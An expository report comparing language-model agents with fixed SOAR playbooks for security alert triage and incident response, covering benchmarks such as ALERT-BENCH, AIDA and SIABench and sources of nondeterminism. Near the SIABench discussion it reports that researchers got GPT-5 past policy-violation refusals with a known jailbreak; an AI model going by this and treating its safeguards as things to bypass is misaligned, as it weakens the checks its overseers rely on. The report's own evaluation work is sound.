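# Delegating incident response to language-model agents or to fixed SOAR playbooks

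## How a playbook and a language-model agent each turn an alert into an action

Incident response is the work of containing a cyberattack, removing the attacker and restoring the affected systems and data. In many organizations it falls to a security operations center (SOC), the team that monitors systems and investigates alerts. Since the mid-2010s, SOCs have been able to buy software that automates parts of this work with playbooks, which are workflows whose conditions, branches and actions someone writes before the incident. More recently, researchers and vendors have begun to give some of the same work to agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading data, calling tools and choosing its next step based on what it has read.

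Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu describe incident response as largely manual in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, a paper for a February 2026 security symposium. They cite a study in which organizations took 73 days on average to respond and recover. They also found that the use of language models to generate responses was still mostly confined to academic settings, though the first commercial products were appearing.

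### From log entry to alert

Firewalls, servers, laptops and sign-in systems write log entries all day. *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (Bridges, Rice and colleagues, 2022) mentions a visit to one security operations centre (SOC) where logs reached 100 gigabytes a day. In the team's experience, nearly all SOCs feed these records into a SIEM (security information and event management), a system that collects logs, raises alerts and lets analysts search the records. According to *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), a well-configured SIEM applies rules, filters and a baseline of normal activity to the incoming data and raises an alert when something looks unusual.

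An alert means only that a rule has matched, and plenty of harmless activity matches rules too. ASD's ACSC warns that analysts who face large numbers of false alarms may miss real incidents or get to them late. Someone therefore has to triage each alert, which means making the first decision about whether to close or escalate it. According to Bridges and colleagues, a junior analyst usually works through a roughly scripted set of checks, gathers related records from several systems, and either dismisses the event or passes it to a more senior colleague. Software can also perform scripted checks, and most of the early case for automating the SOC rested on this.

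### SOAR and the parts of a playbook

Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software runs playbooks across an organization's security tools. *A Mathematical Framework for Evaluation of SOAR Tools with Limited Survey Data* (2021) distinguishes orchestration, which joins separate tools on a single platform, from automation, which reduces the manual effort of investigating and responding. A SIEM mainly collects and searches data, and SOAR tools add the workflows, although the products overlap and some SOAR platforms have a SIEM built in.

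Security orchestration predates the label “SOAR”, which the research firm Gartner coined in its present sense in 2017. *A Multi-Vocal Review of Security Orchestration* (Islam, Babar and Nepal, 2020) covers 95 academic and trade texts from 2007 to 2017 and finds no common definition of “security orchestration”. Some vendors used the term to mean connecting tools through their programming interfaces, while others meant the automatic response itself. The security writer Bruce Schneier, then at IBM, used it for an arrangement in which computers automate certain activities and a person coordinates them.

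In *Market Guide for Security Orchestration, Automation and Response Solutions*, Gartner analysts Lawson and Shoard (2023) trace SOAR products to three older kinds of software: platforms for managing incident cases, tools for orchestration and automation, and stores of intelligence about known threats. Larger companies then bought many of the specialist vendors. Demisto, for instance, launched in 2015. Palo Alto Networks bought it in 2019, and it became Cortex XSOAR, according to the analyst firm KuppingerCole. By June 2023, Lawson and Shoard saw stand-alone SOAR turning into a feature of other security products. They found that buyers had automated a fairly small number of repetitive jobs, such as sorting the suspicious emails that employees report, and that the “autonomous SOC” described in sales literature remained “elusive”.

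Bridges and colleagues ran what they describe as the first hands-on user study of SOAR tools. The 24 participants, 21 of them from four US Navy SOCs, worked investigations with and without six commercial tools. The tools made participants more efficient and reduced switching between screens, though tickets may have become less accurate or complete. How each SOC configures its tool mattered a great deal, as one would expect when most of the software's useful content is specific to the SOC.

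That content is the playbook. OASIS’s *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, a 2023 standard for writing playbooks that different organizations and products can share, defines one as a workflow containing a set of steps that follow a logical process. In practice a response playbook has up to five kinds of part:

- A trigger starts it. This may be an alert, a schedule or a person pressing a button.
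- Lookups fetch facts from other systems, such as the owner of an account.
- Conditions test those facts and select a branch.
- Actions do something: open a ticket, block an address, revoke a credential.
- Approval steps halt the run until a person answers. They put an approval gate into effect, a rule that an action may not run until a named person has authorized it.

Running a playbook takes very little software. SOARCA's *Executable playbooks*, the documentation of an open-source program that runs playbooks in the OASIS format, lists only four step types for version 1.0: start, action, if/else and end. The standard also gives every playbook an identifier and every version a modification time, so two people can check whether they are reading the same text.

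Writing a good playbook takes more than a security analyst. ASD's ACSC wants security staff to choose which parts of the response to automate, engineers to design the automation, developers to work out its effect on in-house software, and lawyers or compliance staff to assess the regulatory consequences. If the playbook is wrong, the platform may mistake ordinary behavior for an incident and isolate a system that people need. The agency considers SOAR unsuitable for most organizations without an established SIEM and an experienced team. Even a good team's playbook covers only the situations its author thought of.

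### The agent’s loop

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a survey of 100 peer-reviewed papers, explain an agent by contrast with a language model on its own. The bare model takes one prompt and returns one response. An agent observes the current state, selects an action, executes it and reasons over the result before choosing the next. In a SOC the cycle runs roughly like this:

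1. An ordinary program assembles the context, meaning all the text that the model will read. It contains standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the alert.
2. The model reads the context and produces output. This is either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request to run a function, consisting of the tool’s name and its arguments.
3. The surrounding program runs the function. The model has no other way to touch anything.
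4. The program adds the result to the context, and the model reads the whole of it again, now with the new material at the end, and produces its next output.

The loop stops when the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit on steps or time. Whatever a tool returns (log lines, a colleague's comment in a ticket, the subject line of an email) enters the same context as the instructions, and the model's next output depends on all of it.

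The meaning of “agent” varies. Nie and colleagues found the word applied both to a single model with tools and to teams of models with separate planners and critics. In a December 2024 engineering post, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reserves it for systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic uses “workflow” for systems in which models and tools follow predefined code paths. By that definition, a playbook that uses a language model to summarize an alert at step four is still a workflow, because the model does not choose step five.

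### Investigating, recommending, executing

The harm a wrong output can do depends on what the system is allowed to do with it. An agent that only investigates may search and read. An agent that recommends also proposes a response, which a person accepts or rejects. An agent that executes carries out the response itself, so it needs response authority, which is permission to change systems, such as by disabling an account, without a person deciding each time.

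Research systems exist at each of these levels. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), several coordinated models query log sources, judge whether an alert is genuine, and stop there. Hammar and colleagues built a recommender whose model reads logs and threat information, generates several candidate responses, simulates the outcome of each, and offers the operator the one with the shortest expected recovery time. A response can take any form, such as a single command or a paragraph of advice, since a person can understand either. *AgentSOC* (2026) proposes a closed-loop design that goes from alert to hypothesis to action. It also compares how different approaches select the response: by the analyst's discretion in a manual SOC, by a fixed playbook under SOAR, by an analyst choosing among suggestions from a model acting as "copilot", and by a risk ranking in the proposed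 agent.

A pointless log search wastes a few seconds, but disabling the wrong account locks out an employee or, if a payroll job runs under that account, stops the payroll. The harm is the same whether an agent or a playbook disables the account, and organizations have let playbooks take such actions for as long as SOAR has existed. However, a manager who authorizes a playbook can first read the exact conditions under which it will act. An agent that chooses its own actions has no such list of conditions unless someone builds one around it.

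*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which ASD's ACSC in Australia wrote with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organizations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, since the alternatives may carry less risk. According to TechInformed, the guidance also cautions against giving agents broad or unrestricted access and recommends starting with low-risk tasks before widening their autonomy. Nie and colleagues similarly conclude that the field has built agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behavior.

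### An invented alert and its playbook

In a hypothetical case, an employee's account signs in from Leeds at 09:10 and from Toronto at 09:50. Nobody can travel that far in forty minutes, so a SIEM rule triggers an alert, which goes to the SOAR platform.

Somebody else may have the employee's password, but there are also ordinary explanations. The most common is the company VPN, the encrypted connection remote staff use to reach internal systems. Traffic sent through it appears to come from the location of the VPN's server. The playbook for this alert therefore runs three yes-or-no checks on the second sign-in, in a fixed order.

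The playbook first checks whether the sign-in address belongs to the company VPN and, if it does, closes the alert. If not, it checks whether the sign-in passed phishing-resistant authentication, such as a hardware key that will not respond to a fake login page. If it did, a stolen password is an unlikely explanation, and the playbook opens a ticket for an analyst. Otherwise, it checks whether the account is privileged, meaning that it has administrator rights. If the account is privileged, the playbook asks a person to approve disabling it, because disabling an administrator can interrupt services that many people use. If not, the playbook revokes the account's sessions and disables the account, since disabling it alone may leave an open session running for a while.

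Three questions with two answers each make eight input combinations, which lead to four outcomes:

| Company VPN address? | Phishing-resistant sign-in? | Privileged account? | Combinations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Either | 4 | Close the alert |
| No | Yes | Either | 2 | Open a ticket |
| No | No | Yes | 1 | Ask a person to approve disabling the account |
| No | No | No | 1 | Revoke the sessions and disable the account |

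Only the last row uses response authority. The first row also deserves some suspicion, because closing an alert ends all scrutiny of the sign-in, even though it changes no system. If an intruder has got onto the VPN, their sign-in falls under this row and the alert is closed.

The playbook's author decided every cell of this table in advance, perhaps a year before the Toronto sign-in. At run time, the platform looks up three facts in a list of VPN addresses, the sign-in log and the staff directory, respectively, and copies the account name from a field in the alert. The logic is deterministic, so the same inputs, including the replies of outside systems, always produce the same output. If the employee has sent the help desk a good explanation, it has no effect on the playbook's output, because no step fetches the message.

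### The same alert through an agent

The alert could also go to an agent that can search logs, read tickets and disable accounts. Its instructions are to investigate, disable the account if the evidence points to a compromise, and otherwise close the alert with a reason. In this example, the Toronto address is outside the VPN, the sign-in used a password and a code from a text message, and the account is ordinary. On these facts, the playbook reaches the last row of the table and disables the account at once.

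The agent's first output might be a tool call that searches the logs for the account's sign-ins over the past week. The result shows that the Toronto address is new and that whoever signed in opened the mailbox straight away. The model could now issue a call to disable the account, but suppose it first issues one to read the employee's recent tickets. A ticket from the previous afternoon includes a note that he is testing a mobile provider that routes his traffic through Canada and that the help desk has told him to carry on. The model may well then treat the sign-in as harmless and close the alert, citing the ticket.

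Without the note, and with everything else unchanged, the model's more likely next output is a tool call to disable the account, with the account's name as an argument that the model itself has written. The three facts that the playbook tests are the same in both cases. The difference comes from a few lines of text that did not exist when the agent was configured, and the agent found them only because it happened to look in the tickets. Another run might not look there, or might weigh the note differently.

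This is both the attraction of an agent and the difficulty with it. A person handling the alert would want to know about the mobile provider. For the playbook to use the same information, its author would have had to anticipate such notes, add a lookup for them, and find a condition that separates a good explanation from a bad one, which is hard to write as a yes-or-no test on a data field.

The agent's designers wrote its instructions and chose its tools beforehand, and the tools limit what it can do. This agent has no tool for revoking sessions, so even when it reaches the same conclusion as the playbook, its response is weaker because an intruder may keep an open session for a time. Nothing described so far makes the agent wait for approval before it disables an administrator's account. A designer could ask for that in the instructions, but building it into the tool would enforce it even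 if the agent didn't follow them.

### Workflows that call agents, and agents that call workflows

Some vendors now sell playbooks and agents together. Elastic's *From Alert Fatigue to Agentic Response* describes two features of its own security product that can call each other. Both are available as a technical preview.

In one of Elastic's examples, a correlated set of alerts starts a workflow, which looks up every host, user and file involved and passes the results to a triage agent. The agent checks them against related logs and writes an investigation summary, which the workflow posts to a case for an analyst to read. The model's output here is text, and the steps before and after it are fixed.

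The other direction leaves more to the model. An analyst types a request to isolate the host involved in an alert. The agent works out from the conversation which host that is, presents its plan, and triggers a host-isolation workflow that engineers wrote earlier. The engineers fixed the steps in advance, but the agent chooses the workflow and the target at run time, and if it picks the wrong host, the workflow will still isolate it. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) makes the general point that selecting a playbook does not make its action safe, particularly when the evidence is incomplete or the environment contains protected services.

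*Toward Robust Security Orchestration and Automated Response in Security Operations Centers* (2025) proposes combining the two approaches by having agents write a playbook as code for each incident and then run it. The playbook has steps and branches like any other, but nobody has reviewed it before the incident, so it should be grouped with agents when deciding response authority.

For the Toronto sign-in, the first arrangement could keep the three questions unchanged and call an agent only after the playbook opens a ticket, to collect background for the analyst. Under the second, the agent would investigate freely and then call a "disable account" workflow. That workflow could check for administrator rights, wait for approval if the account has them, and revoke the sessions, which the agent could not do on its own.

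## How accurate agents are, and what playbooks fail to cover

The usual argument for agents is that they can handle situations a playbook's author did not foresee. This argument holds only if playbooks fail in ways that matter and agents do better in those cases.

### How a playbook goes wrong

The invented playbook has an outcome for every combination of answers, so a case that needs a missing branch goes down the nearest existing one without causing an error message. The employee with the Canadian mobile connection is locked out just as a thief with his password would be, and the SOC learns of the mistake when he calls the help desk.

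A changed log format can have a similar effect. Suppose the playbook recognizes phishing-resistant authentication by looking for the value "security key" in one field of the sign-in log, and an update to the sign-in system renames that value "passkey". The playbook now answers no to the second question for everyone who uses a hardware key. Staff who travel with a key start to lose access to their accounts, whereas before the update an analyst would have received a ticket. Because the playbook is deterministic, it repeats the mistake on every such alert until somebody corrects the condition. A language model would probably interpret "passkey" correctly, since it does not depend on an exact match.

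Either repair takes minutes once someone knows what to change. Working that out is harder, because it requires a person who understands both the playbook and the systems around it. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) argues that playbooks are difficult to keep up to date as threats and system architectures change because they rely on security experts for their configuration, citing a 2024 study of incident response playbooks by Schlette and colleagues. It also cites a 2022 usability study by Stevens and colleagues for the claim that playbooks consist of generic actions which non-experts find hard to interpret and carry out.

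Only the complaint about upkeep applies well to SOAR. The playbooks that Hammar and colleagues describe are largely documents for people to read, often more than 40 pages long. A SOAR platform cannot run a vague step such as "contain the affected systems", so whoever writes an automated playbook has to be specific. Automated playbooks still depend on experts to keep them current, and the problem may even be worse for them, since a person reading an outdated document might notice that it is outdated. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) also write in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* that SOAR platforms need substantial customization and manual effort to handle varied and changing incidents, but they cite only a company blog as support.

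### Five agent designs on the same alerts

Closing a false alarm safely requires local context. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues built a triage test, ALERT-BENCH, to measure how well agents gather that context, and published the results in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (October 2026).

The alerts came from replaying four days of recorded logs through a working SIEM. The logs belong to a research dataset that contains a staged attack. Of the 1,247 alerts sampled, 225 belonged to the attack and 1,022 did not. Most of the attack alerts came from early probing of a web server. Guessing directory names produced 126 of them, and scanning a WordPress site for known weaknesses produced 94. Three more came from a scan for running services, and two from when the attacker gained administrator rights.

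An agent received one alert at a time and had to decide whether to escalate or dismiss it. It had to gather its own evidence, and could search the SIEM for related alerts and events, count and compare alerts over time, and identify hosts. The team tested five common agent designs with the same tools and the same model, GPT-4.1 from April 2025, which was about eighteen months old when the study appeared.

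| Design | How it reaches a decision | Attacks missed, of 225 | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three tool calls, then decides | 91 | 40.4% |
| ReAct | Makes up to five calls, choosing each after reading the last result | 116 | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 | 54.2% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticizes its own decision, then revises it | 115 | 51.1% |
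| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 | 70.2% |

The false-negative rate is the share of real attacks that a system wrongly closes as harmless. The figures for ReAct and Self-Refine are derived from other totals in the paper. The simplest design did best and used the fewest tokens (fragments of text), at 5,075 per alert. Chain-of-Verification used 33,438 and missed more than two thirds of the attacks.

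The agents missed attacks partly because they tended to dismiss alerts when their searches found nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. The other designs showed the same tendency, and 211 of the 602 missed attacks across all five designs came from investigations that had retrieved nothing.

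For the Toronto sign-in, an agent might search the mailbox log for the half hour before 09:50 instead of the half hour after it. The search would return nothing, because the intruder had not yet arrived. The agent would have learned only that one query over one period found no match, but an agent with the habits that Tsegai and colleagues observed would probably close the alert as harmless.

Overall accuracy makes it hard to spot the habit of dismissing alerts when a search finds no records, because most alerts in a SOC are harmless. Investigations that found no records led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 wrong ones. These figures don't prove that the empty searches caused the errors, since an attack that leaves few traces may be both harder to find and harder to judge. But one comparison supports the paper's interpretation that they did. Of the 120 attack alerts where both Direct-Prompt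 and ReAct found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. ReAct did worse overall largely because it found no records more often.

Asking the model to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 decisions and introduced errors in 79, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and introduced errors in 132. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the model had found no new records and had only reread the same material.

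The agents also put no more work into dismissing an alert than into escalating it, although a dismissed alert may never be reviewed again. Four of the five designs retrieved fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one.

The tools could have caught most of the missed attacks. Of the 225, 199 were caught by at least one of the five designs, and only 26 were missed by all five. Each design ran once per alert, so some of their disagreement may be variation from run to run.

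### A design that makes dismissal harder

Tsegai and colleagues then built a sixth design, AIDA, to address these faults. Its components share a ledger that they can add to but not edit. A model acting as the Strategist chooses up to five searches and must then record a proposed verdict with the evidence for it. Ordinary code runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed. A separate call to the model, the Adversary, checks the verdict and evidence for contradictions and gaps without seeing the Strategist's reasoning. Another separate call, the Judge, decides or asks for more evidence, for at most three rounds. It may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless explanation or the investigation has been thorough enough to justify closing the alert.

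In one example, an account logs in to its mailbox seven times in three minutes from a single internal address. The Strategist classifies this as an attack, with a stated confidence of 0.95, because the logins are too close together for a person. The Adversary points out that the ledger contains no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismisses the alert.

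On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 7 attacks, a false-negative rate of 3.1%. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, close to the 18.0% that were attacks. The reported precision implies that about 12 of its 230 escalations were harmless, or 1.2% of all the harmless alerts. At that rate, a SOC with 10,000 harmless alerts a day would get nearly 120 needless escalations. Processing those 10,000 alerts would cost around $1,100 a day at the reported rate of about 11 cents per alert.

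The division into roles may explain little of the improvement. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone scored 0.917 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of escalations that were justified. The full design scored 0.952, but the difference was within the statistical uncertainty. In the main test, the Judge overturned 31 verdicts, all of them false alarms. This reduced analysts' workload but did not catch any missed attacks.

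Most of the gain in attacks caught must therefore come from the Strategist, and its instructions fit the test closely. They state that the alert text may be the only signal of scanning and reconnaissance, and that finding no related events doesn't show an alert is harmless. Scanning or probing produced 223 of the 225 attack alerts. The team had also adjusted the instructions for AIDA's roles using 170 other alerts from the same four days.

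Results from a second scenario, which included password cracking, remote commands and data theft, are somewhat reassuring about this. With its instructions unchanged, AIDA caught 19 of about 20 attack alerts, with a precision of 0.905. However, the number of attacks is small, and both scenarios come from the same family of datasets. In the one miss, the Strategist searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once in a long sweep, and the search returned only the alert it had started from. The Adversary and the Judge accepted this incomplete evidence.

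AIDA's results vary widely with the model it uses. With Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, it matched its GPT-4.1 score on the 300-alert subset. F1 fell to 0.717 with the much larger GPT-OSS 120B and to 0.098 with Llama 3.1 8B. A SOC that adopts the design would therefore have to retest it with its own model. Tsegai and colleagues present AIDA as support for analysts and recommend human review of high-impact decisions.

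### What a fixed rule would have done

The study includes only designs that use a language model, and no playbooks. But the paper lists how many attack alerts and harmless alerts each detection rule produced, which is enough to work out how a very simple playbook would have performed.

Detection rule 31101 fires when a web server answers a request with an HTTP 400 error, which indicates a problem with the request. Rule 31151 fires when the same source causes such errors repeatedly. In the sample, rule 31101 produced 187 attack alerts and rule 31151 produced 33. A playbook with one condition, which escalated alerts from either rule and closed all others, would have caught 220 of the 225 attack alerts (97.8%) with no false alarms.

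| Method | Attacks missed | Harmless alerts escalated | Share of all alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 | 1 | 10.8% |
| AIDA | 7 | 12 | 18.4% |
| Fixed rule | 5 | 0 | 17.6% |

The numbers of harmless alerts for Direct-Prompt and AIDA follow from the reported scores. On these alerts, one line of logic that needs almost no computation does better than the best agent.

This does not mean the SOC should use the rule, because anyone who picks 31101 and 31151 from the table already knows which alerts belonged to the attack, while a real playbook has to be written before the attack. But AIDA's designers had also worked with alerts from the scenario. If their 170 development alerts had the same mix as the test sample, about 30 were attacks, nearly all from these two detection rules. An experienced analyst with those 30 alerts might well have written the same condition.

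A bigger problem is that the sample contains no harmless alerts under the two rules. On an ordinary web server, a badly written program or the company's own security scanner can also cause HTTP 400 errors. The playbook would escalate every one of them, which could swamp the analysts on a busy site. Without such alerts, the sample cannot show how often the rule would be wrong, or whether an agent would be any better at telling a faulty program from an attacker.

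The rule's five misses are very probably the three service-scanning alerts and the two alerts for gaining administrator rights, because the two main kinds of probing add up to 220 alerts, the same number that the rule catches. An attacker who has become an administrator is a far more urgent problem than one who is guessing directory names, but the false-negative rate counts each alert equally. AIDA caught only one of those five, but five alerts are too few to compare the methods.

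The comparison reflects the sample more than any general difference between playbooks and agents. When the detection rule almost determines the answer, sorting alerts by rule number will work well, so high accuracy is weak evidence of good judgment. The Toronto alert is different because its detection rule fires for thieves, VPN users and people with unusual mobile providers, so a person or a system has to look up more facts.

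ALERT-BENCH also does not test the ability that would help most in that case, which is finding the employee's note about his mobile provider and giving it the right weight. The agents had no access to help-desk tickets or to records of approved maintenance and planned changes. Tsegai and colleagues note that such information could settle some ambiguous alerts.

### Supplying the evidence in advance

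If agents fail mainly in the search for evidence, one remedy is to fix part of the search in advance, as the system in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* does. It first runs a fixed query that summarizes the network alerts. A model then chooses up to four more queries from a prepared set, may add one of its own, and always runs a keyword search over the text logs. A second call to the model summarizes the results, and a third either gives a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or sends the case back once for more evidence.

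The researchers compared this with a baseline in which the model gave its verdict from the alert and the first summary alone. They used two half-hour sets of logs from one web server, one recorded during an attack and the other when there was none. They invented the alert, which contained only the words "Suspicious behaviour". Each of four models judged each set 100 times.

Without the extra queries, no model returned a malicious verdict. With them, each of the four models recognized the attack in 81 to 100 of 100 runs. The paper's discussion describes the baseline's failures as benign verdicts, but its results table lists most of them as uncertain. Those failures are less serious, because an analyst would presumably look at an uncertain case. On the harmless logs, the full system wrongly returned a malicious verdict in only 2 of 400 runs. GPT-5-mini recognized the attack in every run but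 was also uncertain about the harmless logs in every run, so it would not have saved an analyst any work on them.

A hundred runs on one set of logs show how consistently a model handles that case, but give little evidence about other attacks. The attack included 286 failed logins for a single user, and the instructions told the model to look for repeated login failures and suggested "failure" as a search word. A playbook that counts failed logins would also have caught it. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a model does much better once somebody has arranged for it to receive the relevant records. The models tested were mostly small, inexpensive ones from 2024 and 2025.

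Jajodia and colleagues went further and gave the agent the evidence itself. For the triage part of their benchmark, SIABench, they prepared 135 alerts, each with a recording of the network traffic around it. The agent had to decide from the recording whether the alert was genuine. GPT-5 recognized 52 of the 55 real attacks and all 80 false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized 54 attacks and 73 false alarms. GPT-4o-mini, an older, smaller model, recognized 47 attacks but only 46 false alarms, so it would have sent analysts many of the false alarms.

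GPT-5's false-negative rate on SIABench was about 5%, against 40% or more for the five designs on ALERT-BENCH. This could be because the agents in SIABench did not have to find the right records in a SIEM, because GPT-5 is a newer model than GPT-4.1, or both. Neither study varied both factors, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Many of the false alarms in SIABench also came with recordings that held only harmless traffic, which is cleaner than the data SOC analysts usually see.

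Results differ when the task is to reconstruct a whole incident. The other part of SIABench gave 11 models 25 exercises from training sites for security analysts. The exercises contained 229 questions about topics such as infected files, stolen passwords and copies of a computer's memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered an average of 81.7% of the questions in each exercise correctly, but it got every answer right in only 8 of the 25. GPT-5 averaged 80.7% and got every answer right in 5.

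Early mistakes often spoiled later answers. For instance, an agent that fails to extract a malicious PDF from the recorded traffic cannot answer any of the questions about what the PDF did. In incident response, an agent might correctly identify the first stolen account but miss the second computer the intruder had reached.

The newer models did clearly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, which solved 4 exercises completely, and GPT-4o, which solved 3. Public solutions to the exercises exist, so the models could have seen some of the material in training, even though the researchers reworded the questions and renamed the files. To check, they gave GPT-5 four exercises published after its training data ended, and it answered 17 of 20 questions. GPT-5 also returned policy-violation errors on some of the material. The researchers got it to finish by using a known jailbreak, a prompt that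 makes a model ignore its restrictions, which a SOC could hardly build into its incident response.

### From triage to response

After deciding that the Toronto sign-in is a theft, the next step is to choose a response. That might mean disabling the account, revoking its sessions, searching the mailbox for forwarding rules, or doing several of these in a certain order. Accuracy is harder to define at this stage because more than one response can be acceptable.

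Hammar and colleagues define it through progress. In their paper, a hallucinated action is one that does not reduce the expected time left until recovery, such as patching a weakness that the system doesn't have. Their method tries to catch these actions before it recommends them. As in their earlier recommender, the model proposes several candidate actions, here three, and predicts the time remaining after each. What is new is a consistency score, which the program computes from these predictions:

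λ = exp(−(β/N) · Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)²)

Here N is the number of candidates, Tᵢ is the predicted remaining time after candidate i, T̄ is the average of the predictions, and β sets how quickly disagreement lowers the score. If the predictions agree perfectly, the score is 1. If the score is at or below a threshold, the system abstains, collects outside feedback from a security expert or from a trial on a copy of the network, and generates new candidates. Otherwise it recommends the candidate with the shortest predicted time.

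In the experiments, β and the threshold were both 0.9, which makes the test strict. Predictions of 10, 12 and 11 score about 0.55, and even 10, 10 and 11 score only 0.82. If the predictions are whole numbers, all three have to be identical to pass, and the method then breaks the tie by picking a candidate at random.

The threshold comes with a mathematical guarantee. The team collected 100 sets of candidates in which the preferred action was a hallucination and set the threshold so that a new set of this kind has at most a 5% chance of passing. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as those 100, so it would be weakest for incidents unlike any in the collection. Handling such incidents is the main reason to want an agent. Agreement among the three predictions also doesn't prove that they are correct, because the same model makes all three and can make the same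 mistake each time.

The evaluation used logs from 25 incidents in four public datasets. The method needed an average of 12.02 actions to reach recovery. Three larger models from 2025 were tested without the method: Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the three, with an average of 16.21 actions. Removing the option to abstain raised the share of hallucinated actions from 2% to 6%.

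"Recovery time" in these results counts actions, not minutes. The model only wrote its responses as text, and nothing was run on a real system. The researchers judged the responses against plans they had written themselves from the datasets' descriptions of each attack. The results are evidence about the quality of the model's advice. They do not show what would happen if an agent carried out the same plan on a live network, where a command can fail or interrupt a service missing from the description.

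In an appendix, Hammar and colleagues compare their method with playbooks. Both organize the response by stages such as containment and eviction, and they describe both as support for a person's decision. They say their method has the advantages of not needing experts to configure it, choosing actions specific to the incident, and producing plans of two or three pages instead of 40 or more. They ran no playbook on the 25 incidents, so they argue for these advantages without having measured them. The length and vagueness they criticize are faults of written guides, and the invented playbook for the Toronto sign-in has neither. They also call their method a complement to playbooks.

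The advantage in upkeep is also smaller than it first appears. Someone had to check by hand which actions in the calibration set were hallucinations, and an expert may have to give feedback after an abstention. In the earlier symposium paper, Hammar and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 68,000 examples of incidents and responses, and they report recovery times up to 22% shorter than those of much larger models. But its training data doesn't cover weaknesses found later, so the system also has to be kept current by looking up threat information before it answers.

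They illustrate this with CVE-2021-44228, a software vulnerability from 2021, and a model whose training data ends in 2020. The lookup lets the model propose measures against that particular vulnerability, when otherwise it could only suggest isolating the affected computer. An outdated agent may fall back on a generic response, much as an outdated playbook might, so someone in the SOC still has to keep the agent's information sources current.

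## Why the same alert can produce different responses

An agent with current information may still respond to the same alert in different ways. Suppose an engineer gives it the Toronto alert on Monday and again on Tuesday, with the same logs and tickets. On Monday the agent might read the tickets, find the note about the mobile provider and close the alert. On Tuesday it might disable the account without opening the tickets. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* found some variation of this kind in repeated runs, where not every model recognized the attack every time.

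*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces such differences to separate layers of the system. The software may pick tokens at random, the server may do its arithmetic in a different order, the model may receive different text, or a tool may return a different result. A SOC that wants repeatable responses has to deal with each source separately, because a setting that removes one usually leaves the others in place.

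### Random sampling

A language model produces its output one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The software around the model then converts the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature setting. A lower temperature gives the highest-scoring tokens a larger share of the probability. The software draws one token according to these probabilities.

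Suppose the agent has just read the week's sign-ins for the Toronto account and is about to name its next tool, and, for simplicity, that each tool's name is a single token. If "disable account" scores 14.02, "read tickets" scores 14.00 and every other token scores far lower, then at a temperature of 1 the agent disables the account 50.5% of the time and reads the tickets 49.5% of the time. If the gap between the scores were 3, the agent would choose the higher-scoring tool about 95% of the time.

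A program generates the random numbers for the draw from a starting value, called the seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers. Engineers can therefore repeat the numbers by fixing the seed. They can also set the temperature to zero, which by convention makes the software always take the highest-scoring token. But Hydari and Iqbal point out that a fixed seed makes the output repeatable only if the model, input, sampling settings and numerical execution also stay the same. On a shared server, the numerical execution often changes.

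### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers round most of the numbers they work with. The common double-precision format keeps about 16 significant digits, so just above and below 10¹⁶ it can represent only some of the whole numbers. Adding 1 to −10¹⁶ gives a result that the format cannot hold, and the computer rounds it back to −10¹⁶. The order of addition then changes the answer:

- (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
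- 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) = 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ = 0

Exact arithmetic would give 1 both times. The discrepancies inside a language model are usually much smaller, but a model computes its scores by adding up huge numbers of products, often in formats that keep far fewer digits.

The order of those additions can depend on how many requests the server is handling. Servers group requests from different users into batches because a graphics processor works most efficiently on many at a time. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. When a batch contains only one sum, the processor splits it between two units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When the batch contains four sums, there are enough to give each unit whole sums, so each unit adds the numbers from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. An agent's scores can therefore shift slightly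 depending on how many other people are using the server.

In a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He and colleagues argue that repeated requests get different answers mainly because the load on the server varies, and the batch size varies with it (quoted in Willison, 2025). They reject a common earlier explanation, that parallel parts of the processor finish in an unpredictable order.

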